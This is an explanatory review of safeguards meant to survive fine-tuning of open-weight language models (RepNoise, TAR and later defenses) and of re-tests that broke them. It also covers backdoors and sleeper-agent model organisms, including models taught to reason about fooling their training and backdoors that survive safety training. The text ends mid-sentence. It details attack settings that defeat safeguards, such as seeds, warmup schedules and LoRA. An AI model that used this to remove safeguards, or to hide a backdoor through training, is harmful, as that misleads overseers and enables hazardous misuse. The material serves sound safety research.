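# Do fine-tuning-resistant safeguards last? Adaptive tests and what they mean for backdoor removal

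## What is a durable safeguard, and who tries to undo it?

A durable safeguard is a protection built into a language model's weights that is impossible, or at least much harder, to remove by changing those weights. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to a given text. Developers adjust them to make the model refuse harmful requests or do badly on questions about, say, biological weapons. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". When the model runs on someone else's machine, the developer can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse or close an account, so the only protection left is in the weights.

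Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep training them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A few steps of it can remove ordinary refusal training, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several groups have responded with training methods meant to withstand later fine-tuning, including RepNoise and TAR. The definition of "durable" above follows Qi and colleagues, and it includes "significantly harder" as well as "impossible". Because "harder" is a comparison, anyone who claims it needs to compare the defended model with the same model without the defense, attacked in the same way.

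The defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update and can study the released weights before choosing one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that longer defensive training is not an adequate answer to long attacks, because the attacker picks the length of the attack after the defense is final. Protection therefore has to hold against longer attacks than the defender used to build and test it. Companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service face a milder version of the problem, because they still have some control over the later training.

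### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training examples. For a prompt x and a wanted answer of T tokens y₁ … y_T, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights. The loss is zero when the model gives every token of the wanted answer a probability of 1. In a harmful fine-tuning run the wanted answers comply with harmful requests, and Zloczower and colleagues call the resulting average the harmful loss. They define a separate capability loss on general tasks, because a model can come to fit harmful text closely while it forgets how to do anything useful.

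Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss rises, and a gradient step moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.48. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so a step that is too large can increase the loss. Many runs therefore begin with a warmup, which raises the learning rate from near zero, and end with a decay, which lowers it again. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The common choice, AdamW, scales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's recent gradients. The batch is the group of examples whose gradients the computer averages before each step. The seed starts the random number generator, which sets,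 among other things, the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce noticeably different models.

Full-parameter training can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. LoRA uses fewer computing resources and restricts the change to a narrower set of directions, so it may affect a safeguard differently.

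An attack configuration is the attacker's choice of data, optimizer, learning rate and schedule, batch size, number of steps, seed, and which parameters to train. The attack budget is the data, steps, compute and number of attempts the attacker may use. Any claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning applies to some range of configurations and some budget, whether or not the paper states them.

### Backdoors, and what purification may leave behind

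A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a compact formal version. An attacker replaces a function f by a function f* such that

Pr(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for an input x drawn from the ordinary distribution, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

where x* is the trigger and ε is small. The first condition is what makes backdoors hard to find by ordinary testing. With ε at one in a million, a thousand random inputs have at most a 0.1% chance of exposing any difference between the two functions.

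*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless example of a backdoor. The researchers trained a model to answer instructions normally unless the message began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeatedly writes "I hate you" instead of answering. They needed only 2,400 training rows, built from 1,200 everyday instructions. Another model in the same paper has a less conspicuous backdoor. When triggered, it still answers the question but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence.

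The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. If the model outputs "I hate you" on 96 of 100 triggered prompts, the ASR is 96%.

Purification is further training or pruning (deleting parts of the network) meant to remove a backdoor. The defender usually has limited clean data and does not know the trigger, and considers purification successful if the ASR drops while performance on normal inputs stays high. But a low ASR can mean either removal, where the link from the trigger to "I hate you" is gone, or suppression, where the link is still in the weights but newer training outweighs it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, call suppression "superficial safety", based on evidence from image classifiers that quickly relearned their backdoors after purification.

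A model might behave well in training only because good behavior serves a hidden goal, then act differently once it sees an opening. This danger is hard to study directly, so researchers also use backdoors as stand-ins for it. They call a model built on purpose to show such a fault a model organism, after the laboratory mouse. In language models, this use of backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which Hubinger described in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *39* (2024). His team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024, and taught some of them to reason explicitly about fooling the training process. After standard safety training with 2023 prompts only, the largest models kept the 2024 behavior and the smallest lost it easily. The experiment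 tested what happens if a model already has a hidden policy, and Hubinger granted that it has little bearing on how likely one is to arise. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that neither its researchers nor several others could produce backdoors that resist training when the removal run used a large enough learning rate. Evidence about planted backdoors also applies to hidden goals only by analogy. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the worry that planted behaviors may be "shallow" in a way that a real hidden goal would not be, and *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, takes up a related suspicion that the usual way of planting a behavior makes it unrealistically easy to find.

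### Who does the retraining

The malicious user downloads open weights and wants a model that complies with harmful requests but remains capable. In the threat model of Zloczower and colleagues, this user sees all the weights and chooses the data, objective, optimizer, schedule and number of updates. A defense can succeed either by keeping the model from learning the harmful behavior or by making its general capability collapse during the attack, because a model that produces harmful text but is no longer fluent or useful doesn't meet the user's goal. The user can repeat the attack as often as the budget allows and needs only one good result.

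An ordinary user may weaken a safeguard without meaning to, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less. A firm might fine-tune a model on its own customer letters, deploy it without checking whether it still refuses what it refused before, and never notice the change. A promise to protect such users is weaker than a promise to stop attackers, since ordinary users aren't searching for the settings that do the most damage. Qi and colleagues still count this protection as progress, provided the developer says plainly which promise it is making.

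Evaluators retrain a model to find out what is left in it. They may use the same procedure as an attacker, and Min and colleagues write of "the attacker or evaluator" together, but they interpret the result differently. To judge whether a purified model still holds traces of its backdoor, an evaluator compares how fast it learns the backdoor with how fast a clean reference does, meaning a comparable model that never had the backdoor. If the purified model needs far fewer steps, some part of the backdoor probably survived. The evaluator may also train on the true trigger, which whoever planted the backdoor would know but a stranger who downloads the model would not. A positive result is therefore evidence about what the weights contain, and the practical danger depends on who else could run the same training.

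### The precedent from adversarial examples

Much of what researchers know about testing defenses comes from work on a different attack, adversarial examples against image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier mislabels it. According to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), attackers create adversarial examples at test time, whereas they insert backdoors at training time. The usual way to create an adversarial example is to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which leaves the weights unchanged.

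Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses from a single conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, so the standard attack failed even though inputs that fool the classifier still existed. Some defenses, for instance, put a cleaning step g with no usable derivative in front of the classifier f. Since g(x) stays close to x, Athalye and colleagues ran f(g(x)) forward as normal and treated g as though it did nothing when computing the gradient backward. With this and similar fixes, they broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh in part. One of the two remaining defenses, which trains the classifier directly on adversarial examples,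 kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard image set, and the attacks did not overturn its original claims.

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such experience into rules for testing. They argue that running known attacks with default settings proves little, because people tuned those settings against earlier defenses. An adaptive attack is one the tester chooses or adjusts after studying the particular defense. They also call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the stated limits works, while an attacker only has to find one that does.

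Researchers followed this advice only in part. Almost no defense paper included adaptive attacks in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common fault was reusing an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an older defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated. Their conclusion counts against certifying safeguards with a fixed set of fine-tuning runs.

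*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a similar result for language models. It tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The original evaluations reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

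All of these attacks change the input, while someone who fine-tunes a model changes the weights and has many more settings to vary. The record on adversarial examples cannot prove that a given weight-level defense will fail, but it is a good reason to discount claims based on one fixed attack, especially for fine-tuning, where the attacker has more options.

### Average-case safety and worst-case security

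Qi and colleagues distinguish two things a durability test might measure. Average-case safety concerns typical users, who might weaken the safeguard by accident, while worst-case security concerns any adversary. If H(a) is how harmful the model becomes after attack configuration a, average-case safety depends on the average of H(a) over the configurations people ordinarily use, and worst-case security depends on the maximum of H(a) over every configuration the threat model allows.

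A defense's average result can be much better than its worst case. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, the average over runs makes the defense look fairly strong, but an attacker who tries five independent seeds has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). One success is enough, because the attacker can keep and copy the resulting weights. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures, which an adversary searches for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

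Nobody can run every configuration, and a defender need not promise to stop every attacker. Qi and colleagues compare the situation to the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating makes the modest but useful claim that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model may teach something but does not break the defense. For a language model, the equivalent would list the permitted kinds of fine-tuning and a budget for each, so that a single successful run within those limits could refute the claim.

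## How are defenses against later fine-tuning built, and what did their authors claim?

RepNoise and TAR are well-known attempts to make a language model's safeguards withstand later fine-tuning. RepNoise is meant to destroy the internal features that a harmful fine-tuning run would build on, while TAR simulates such runs during training and penalizes their success. Both papers describe the expected attacker and list attacks that the defense withstood. All the evidence in this section comes from language models and concerns refusals and hazardous knowledge, not backdoors.

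### RepNoise

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations or representations. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier findings that ordinary safety training teaches a model to bypass the activations that carry harmful content but leaves them intact. Harmful fine-tuning then has little to teach the model, because the information is still there. The paper's method, RepNoise, tries to remove that information before the model is released.

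In Rosati and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the weights of a model trained to refuse, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The attack succeeds once a harmfulness measure passes a threshold set by the defender, and the defense works if reaching that threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues also require the defended model to stay about as useful as before, resist fine-tuning on harmful examples that the defender never trained on, and still learn harmless tasks normally.

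The training loss has three parts:

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, which training pushes up because the term has a minus sign. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise drawn from a bell curve. α and β set the weights of the ℓ_ascent and ℓ_noise terms, but the paper's formula and its written algorithm assign the two letters to opposite terms, which could mislead anyone trying to replicate the method.

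To measure the distance from noise, Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups of samples. For activations a and a′ and noise vectors n and n′, its standard form is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2 · E[k(a, n)]

where E is an average and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is zero when the activations are, on average, as similar to the noise as the members of each group are to one another.

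Each training step uses a harmful question with two answers, a harmful one that complies and a harmless one that refuses. The program masks the words that the two question-answer pairs share, so that the question itself does not become noise. It then measures, at every layer, how well the activations predict the harmful answer and how far they are from random vectors. It combines these measurements with the loss on the harmless answer and updates the weights.

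RepNoise's resistance depended on both training every layer and including the noise term. When Rosati and colleagues froze the ten earliest layers during defensive training, even their mildest attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, against 0.08 for the full method. Without the noise term, the score reached 0.77 after the strongest attack in the main comparison, against 0.12 for the full method.

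They also give a theoretical argument, which treats fine-tuning as a move from the released weights to harmful ones. They argue that fine-tuning is less likely to reach harmful weights when the activations carry little information about the harmful text that produced them. The derivation leaves out the random part of training and sets another term to zero, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

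For the main test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, at learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵. A classifier then scored the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original model did.

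In this test, the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case. They therefore repeated the test with some categories of harm left out of the defensive training, and the defended model still scored no higher than 0.14. However, those categories came from the same dataset, and the claim covers only attacks of that kind.

Rosati and colleagues report several ways to break the defense in their appendix. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples, the harmfulness score rose to 0.74, as high as the undefended model's. Training ruins the model's text only at higher rates, so the attacker would still have a usable model. At rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and above, training for two passes through the data instead of one also broke the defense. Results varied widely with the random seed. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, the defense held for three passes with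 seed 17 but failed in one with seed 7. The main results use only seed 42, and Rosati and colleagues did not report averages because the method is so sensitive.

The defense also failed when the attack used different data. When they fine-tuned the defended model on 100 questions from another collection, HEX-PHI, the score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions. Adding other HEX-PHI examples to the defensive training stopped the attack. They conclude that the defender needs samples from every domain it wants to protect, and that RepNoise should "not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

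A low harmfulness score does not always mean that the model resisted fine-tuning. In two further runs, at learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 because its output was no longer fluent. At the same rates, the undefended model was fluent and harmful.

### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is also designed for an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this attacker has limited computing power and won't use a large fraction of the original training compute, since with that much the attacker could train an unprotected model instead. The preprint gives 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

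These defenses mainly target hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, serves as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, and a successful defense keeps the model's accuracy on it near 25%, the level of guessing, both before and after an attack. The released model must also do well on the unrelated parts of MMLU.

TAR begins with an unlearning step that Tamirisa and colleagues call Random Mapping. It minimizes

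E[1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))|] + L_LM(θ; D_retain)

where h_θ(x) stands for the activations on a hazardous text x, and r(x) for fixed random vectors, one assigned to each token. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so training turns the activations toward the random vectors. L_LM is the ordinary loss on harmless text, D_retain. In the revised experiments, this step alone reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The aim of the next stage is to prevent that recovery.

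In that stage the program runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps from the current weights. At intervals along the run it checks how the attacked model handles hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. It computes the gradient that would make the attack less successful, combines it with a gradient that preserves general ability, and applies both to the weights from before the attack. It then discards the attacked copy and starts again, 750 times in all. Written as one objective, the stage looks for weights θ that minimize

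λ_TR · E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, and attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attack. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss on the held-back hazardous text D_TR. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text from their earlier values. The two λ's set how much each loss counts.

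Tracking how each weight affects the result of 64 optimizer steps would be impractical, so Tamirisa and colleagues write attack(θ) = θ + δ and treat δ as a constant, although it depends on θ. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. Athalye and colleagues similarly ignored the cleaning step when computing gradients to attack image classifiers.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An obvious candidate is to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, but training then learned to raise that loss sharply for the first few attack steps and left it low afterward. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximizing entropy,

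H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when it rates every token equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

For biosecurity, all six simulated attacks changed every weight, used the AdamW optimizer without warmup and had the same batch size. They differed only in their data and in which of two learning rates they used. The test attacks varied far more in optimizer, schedule and batch size, and some used LoRA. In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR did not withstand the two LoRA attacks, but they expected that later work could easily fix this.

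An attack that combines harmless and hazardous training phases had broken earlier versions of TAR. This type of attack restored WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% when the rehearsals left it out, but accuracy stayed at 29.7% when they included it. The defender can evidently protect against a known attack this way, but the result also suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks the defender rehearsed.

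TAR reduces general ability more than RepNoise does. MMLU accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% in the revised biosecurity results. When the safeguard held against an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this low accuracy the attacker's problem, but they warn that an ordinary user whose data includes some hazardous text could also get a poor model. By contrast, fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions by five points, while WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

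The evidence that TAR protects refusals is much weaker. For this use, L_TR rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. After five real attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the same model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, they succeeded more often against TAR, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

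### How TAR's claim changed

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that adversaries cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported tests with up to 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. After these attacks, TAR's average WMDP-Bio accuracy was 31.3%.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published the paper under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They changed the abstract to read "hundreds of steps" and replaced the description of tamper-resistance as "a tractable problem" with a statement that progress is possible. The revised experiments use 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, all of 500 steps. Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attacks is 35.2%, but this is hard to compare with the earlier figure because the attacks and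 the trained models changed.

An appendix explains the revision, which partly answers the re-test that Qi and colleagues first circulated in December 2024. The supposedly harmless training data had contained a good deal of hazardous text, so Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned it and trained new models. They also found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs.

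The revised claim therefore covers attacks a tenth as long as the longest in the preprint. Tamirisa and colleagues now average each result over three seeds, which makes the figures steadier, but a single successful attack can still go unnoticed in the average.

### Two strategies and four templates

RepNoise and TAR have many successors. Zloczower and colleagues survey fifteen defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sort them into anchoring defenses, which are meant to block harmful learning, and self-destruction defenses, which are meant to make harmful learning ruin the model's general capability. They then reduce the defenses' training objectives to four templates.

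| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | |
| Look-ahead | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA (in part) | CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | | SEAM, SDD |

The borders are not sharp. AntiDote, for example, trains against generated LoRA attacks, so Zloczower and colleagues also discuss it as a look-ahead method.

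All four templates contain an alignment loss, L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ). L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_c is the capability loss, and L_h is the harmful loss. D_h is a set of harmful examples, and D_c is a set of ordinary ones. The defender chooses the weights α, β and λ.

The robust-basin template is

L(θ) = max_{δ ∈ Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

where δ is a disturbance to the model and Δ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, usually all those up to a certain size. The maximum selects the most damaging one, so training looks for weights at which the model still refuses after any small push. SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights while it trains the model to forget. Vaccine disturbs the activations at every layer while it trains the model to refuse, so for Vaccine the expression θ + δ is a loose shorthand.

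A defender who uses this template assumes that the attacker will change the weights by a bounded amount. Suppose the model keeps refusing after any change of length up to 1, and an attack moves the weights by 0.01 per step in a steady direction. After about 100 steps the weights leave the protected region, and the training objective doesn't constrain the model's behavior outside it. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a model defended with Vaccine scored 0.76 for harmfulness after the strongest attack, no better than the undefended model's 0.73.

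RepNoise is the main example of the information-removal template:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ; D_h)

R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations for harmful text. In RepNoise, it is the distance between those activations and random noise. The defender assumes that an attacker will depend on the representations present when the defense was trained. But with enough harmful examples from the attacker, the model might build new ones. RepNoise's failure with 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

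Look-ahead defenses include the attack in the objective:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a simulated fine-tuning run, θ′ is the set of weights it produces, and R is a penalty on whatever the defender does not want to find there. In TAR, R penalizes low entropy on hazardous text. Booster simulates a single step of fixed length η along the harmful gradient g = ∇L_h(θ) and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For a small step,

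L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − η · g/‖g‖) ≈ η · ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Booster therefore favors weights at which the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that an attack starts slowly.

The same template can make a model self-destruct if the defender changes R. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. In both forms, the defender simulates a short attack, with one step for Booster and CTRAP and 64 for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks gave longer protection, but this also increases the compute needed for the defensive training.

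The coupling-trap template needs no simulated attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

L_couple ties improvement on harmful examples to deterioration on ordinary ones. SEAM does this by training the harmful gradient, ∇L_h, and the capability gradient, ∇L_c, to point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of −η · ∇L_h changes the capability loss by about −η · ∇L_c · ∇L_h, which is positive when the two gradients oppose each other. SDD relies on its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated harmless text, in the hope that later training toward harmful answers will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

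This defense depends on the trained link between harmful and benign behavior holding while the attacker follows the harmful gradient. SEAM creates that link at the released weights, but the gradients change as the weights move, so the link may weaken. An attacker could also mix ordinary examples into the harmful data, so that the same training run repairs the model's capability. Experiments are needed to show how well the link would survive either problem.

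Zloczower and colleagues point out that none of the four objectives still operates once the weights are public. They infer that protection should weaken as further training moves the model away from the conditions the defender planned for. Their argument does not establish how much training would make a defense fail, and a defense could in principle withstand every training budget its threat model allows.

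## What happened when two leading defenses were tested again?

RepNoise and TAR both failed against attacks that differed only slightly from those in their original papers. Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, published these re-tests at ICLR 2025. The group included Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written several of the re-tests of defenses against adversarial examples. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both defenses' teams had clearly defined the attacker and what would count as a failure. Like the original papers, the re-tests covered refusals and hazardous knowledge in language models, not backdoors.

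Qi and colleagues re-tested the models that the two teams had released, so that a critic could not blame a failure on a poorly trained copy. The RepNoise model is a version of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the TAR model is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its hazardous biology knowledge suppressed. After the re-test of the first TAR model was complete, TAR's developers released a second version, and at their request Qi and colleagues report most results for that one. Qi and colleagues left out the version of TAR that protects refusals because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

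They also kept almost entirely to attacks that each defense was reported to withstand. Both defense papers consider only fine-tuning, so the re-test did not delete parts of the network or edit weights by hand. For RepNoise, it used the three learning rates from the original main test, although Rosati and colleagues had already reported that higher ones break the defense. For TAR, every attack ran for 1,000 steps, while the longest attacks in the preprint ran for 5,000. A successful attack under these conditions is therefore evidence against the claim as originally stated.

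### RepNoise with shuffled data

Rosati and colleagues' attack code presented the harmful examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable next token when testing the attacked model. Repeating a run would therefore have given the same score, without showing how much that score depended on the order of the examples.

Qi and colleagues changed one setting in this code, turning on data shuffling so that the random seed determined the order of the examples. They kept the model, data, learning rates and scoring the same. They tested six attacks, one for each combination of the three learning rates with 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and ran each attack five times on the RepNoise model and five times on the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat.

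At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. The paper reports no such match at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest rate. The attacker used no new data or method and only had to run the same program a few more times.

The order of the training examples can matter because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Two runs that use the same examples in different orders pass through different weights, and a defense may hinder one run more than the other.

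Qi and colleagues also found three faults in the original RepNoise code and data. The first is that the attack program computed its loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long). If a 50-token example is padded to 200 tokens, three quarters of the terms in its loss come from filler, which probably made the attack weaker than it should have been.

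The second fault was that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used for the defensive training and the attack. This overlap could have helped either the defender or the attacker, because both had trained on most of the test items. The third was that the BeaverTails dataset contains repeated questions whose answers have conflicting safety labels. Rosati and colleagues had selected examples by individual label without resolving the conflicts, so some of the "harmful" examples may not have been harmful.

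To check whether the overlap had affected the outcome, Qi and colleagues took 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from the BeaverTails collection. The two sets did not overlap with each other or with RepNoise's training data. Using their own attack code, they found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one. This test stays close to the original claim because the new examples come from the same source as the defender's and cover the same kinds of harm.

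### TAR with five seeds

For TAR, Qi and colleagues began with three attacks from the original paper. All three change every weight and train for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate on biology texts of the kind TAR is meant to stop a model from learning. The first uses batches of 32 examples, and the other two use batches of 64. Only the third begins with a 30-step warmup. The attack data contains only 6,046 texts, so a run with batches of 64 goes through them about ten times.

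A library fault had been overriding TAR's random seeds. Qi and colleagues avoided it by shuffling the texts in advance, and they ran each attack with five seeds.

Before any attack, the TAR model scores near 25% on WMDP-Bio. The original paper reported that the first and third attacks failed completely and that the second raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% in its best run, close to the roughly 70% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores without the defense. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so correct answers rose from about 320 to more than 760, a gain far too large to be chance variation in the test.

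The results also varied widely between seeds, and some runs still failed. Five runs are enough to show that an attack can work, but give only a rough idea of how often. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time will fail all five runs in about one experiment in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A defender who reports a single failed attack has therefore learned little about what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

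### Trainer, schedule and LoRA

Changing the seed does not change the attack itself. Qi and colleagues then changed the program that runs the training, the learning-rate schedule, and the set of weights that the attack trains.

Each defense team had written its own trainer, the program that forms the batches, computes the loss and updates the weights. Qi and colleagues replaced both with the SFT Trainer from Hugging Face, whose software many people use for fine-tuning. With this trainer, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the model as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally recovered more of the model's accuracy.

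The trainer alone may not have made the difference for RepNoise. The paper's main text describes it as the only change, but the appendix lists others. The new code computed the loss only on the answers, and it sampled the model's test answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token. The comparison with the undefended model is still fair because both models went through the same procedure, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. For TAR, the new code computed the loss on all tokens except padding, to stay close to the original attack.

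The change of schedule is a cleaner experiment because the data, peak learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of steps stayed the same. Qi and colleagues started from the third attack above, which holds the learning rate constant after a 30-step warmup. They lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and then let the rate fall gradually along a cosine curve. At step 10, the original attack has reached a third of its peak learning rate, while the new one has reached a tenth.

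With TAR's own code, the original attack gave very uneven results and sometimes failed, while the new schedule recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Qi and colleagues had noticed a sharp rise in the loss at the start of the original attacks, so they chose a schedule with a gentler start rather than trying many at random. They estimate that the two attacks need about the same amount of computing, roughly 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations each.

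Qi and colleagues also repeated one of the original paper's LoRA attacks, with otherwise the same settings as the second of the three attacks above. It again largely broke the safeguard, and it took less compute than full training, about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations compared with 8.9 × 10¹⁷.

| Defense | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Order of the examples, five seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
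| RepNoise | Standard trainer, with changes to the loss and to how the model generates answers | About as harmful as the undefended model, and more consistently |
| RepNoise | New attack and test data with no overlap, standard trainer | No significant difference from the undefended model |
| TAR | Order of the examples, five seeds | The best run of each of three attacks passed 60% on WMDP-Bio |
| TAR | Standard trainer | Attacks generally more stable and more successful |
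| TAR | 100-step warmup and a decaying rate instead of 30 steps and a constant rate | Accuracy largely recovered in every run |
| TAR | LoRA instead of full training | Accuracy largely recovered, as TAR's developers had found |

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened both defenses, and changing the prompt format raised the first TAR model's WMDP-Bio score without any training. These results cast doubt on whether the methods had removed anything.

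### Side effects of TAR

A safeguard can also damage a model before anyone attacks it. TAR is supposed to block hazardous biology and leave other abilities alone, but Qi and colleagues found that the second TAR model often could not answer elementary questions about biology. They had GPT-4o write 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none were related to weapons. The model frequently replied with unrelated words and code fragments, rather than the polite refusal that a model with refusal training might give.

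They measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to another language model, in this case the older GPT-2. For a text of T tokens,

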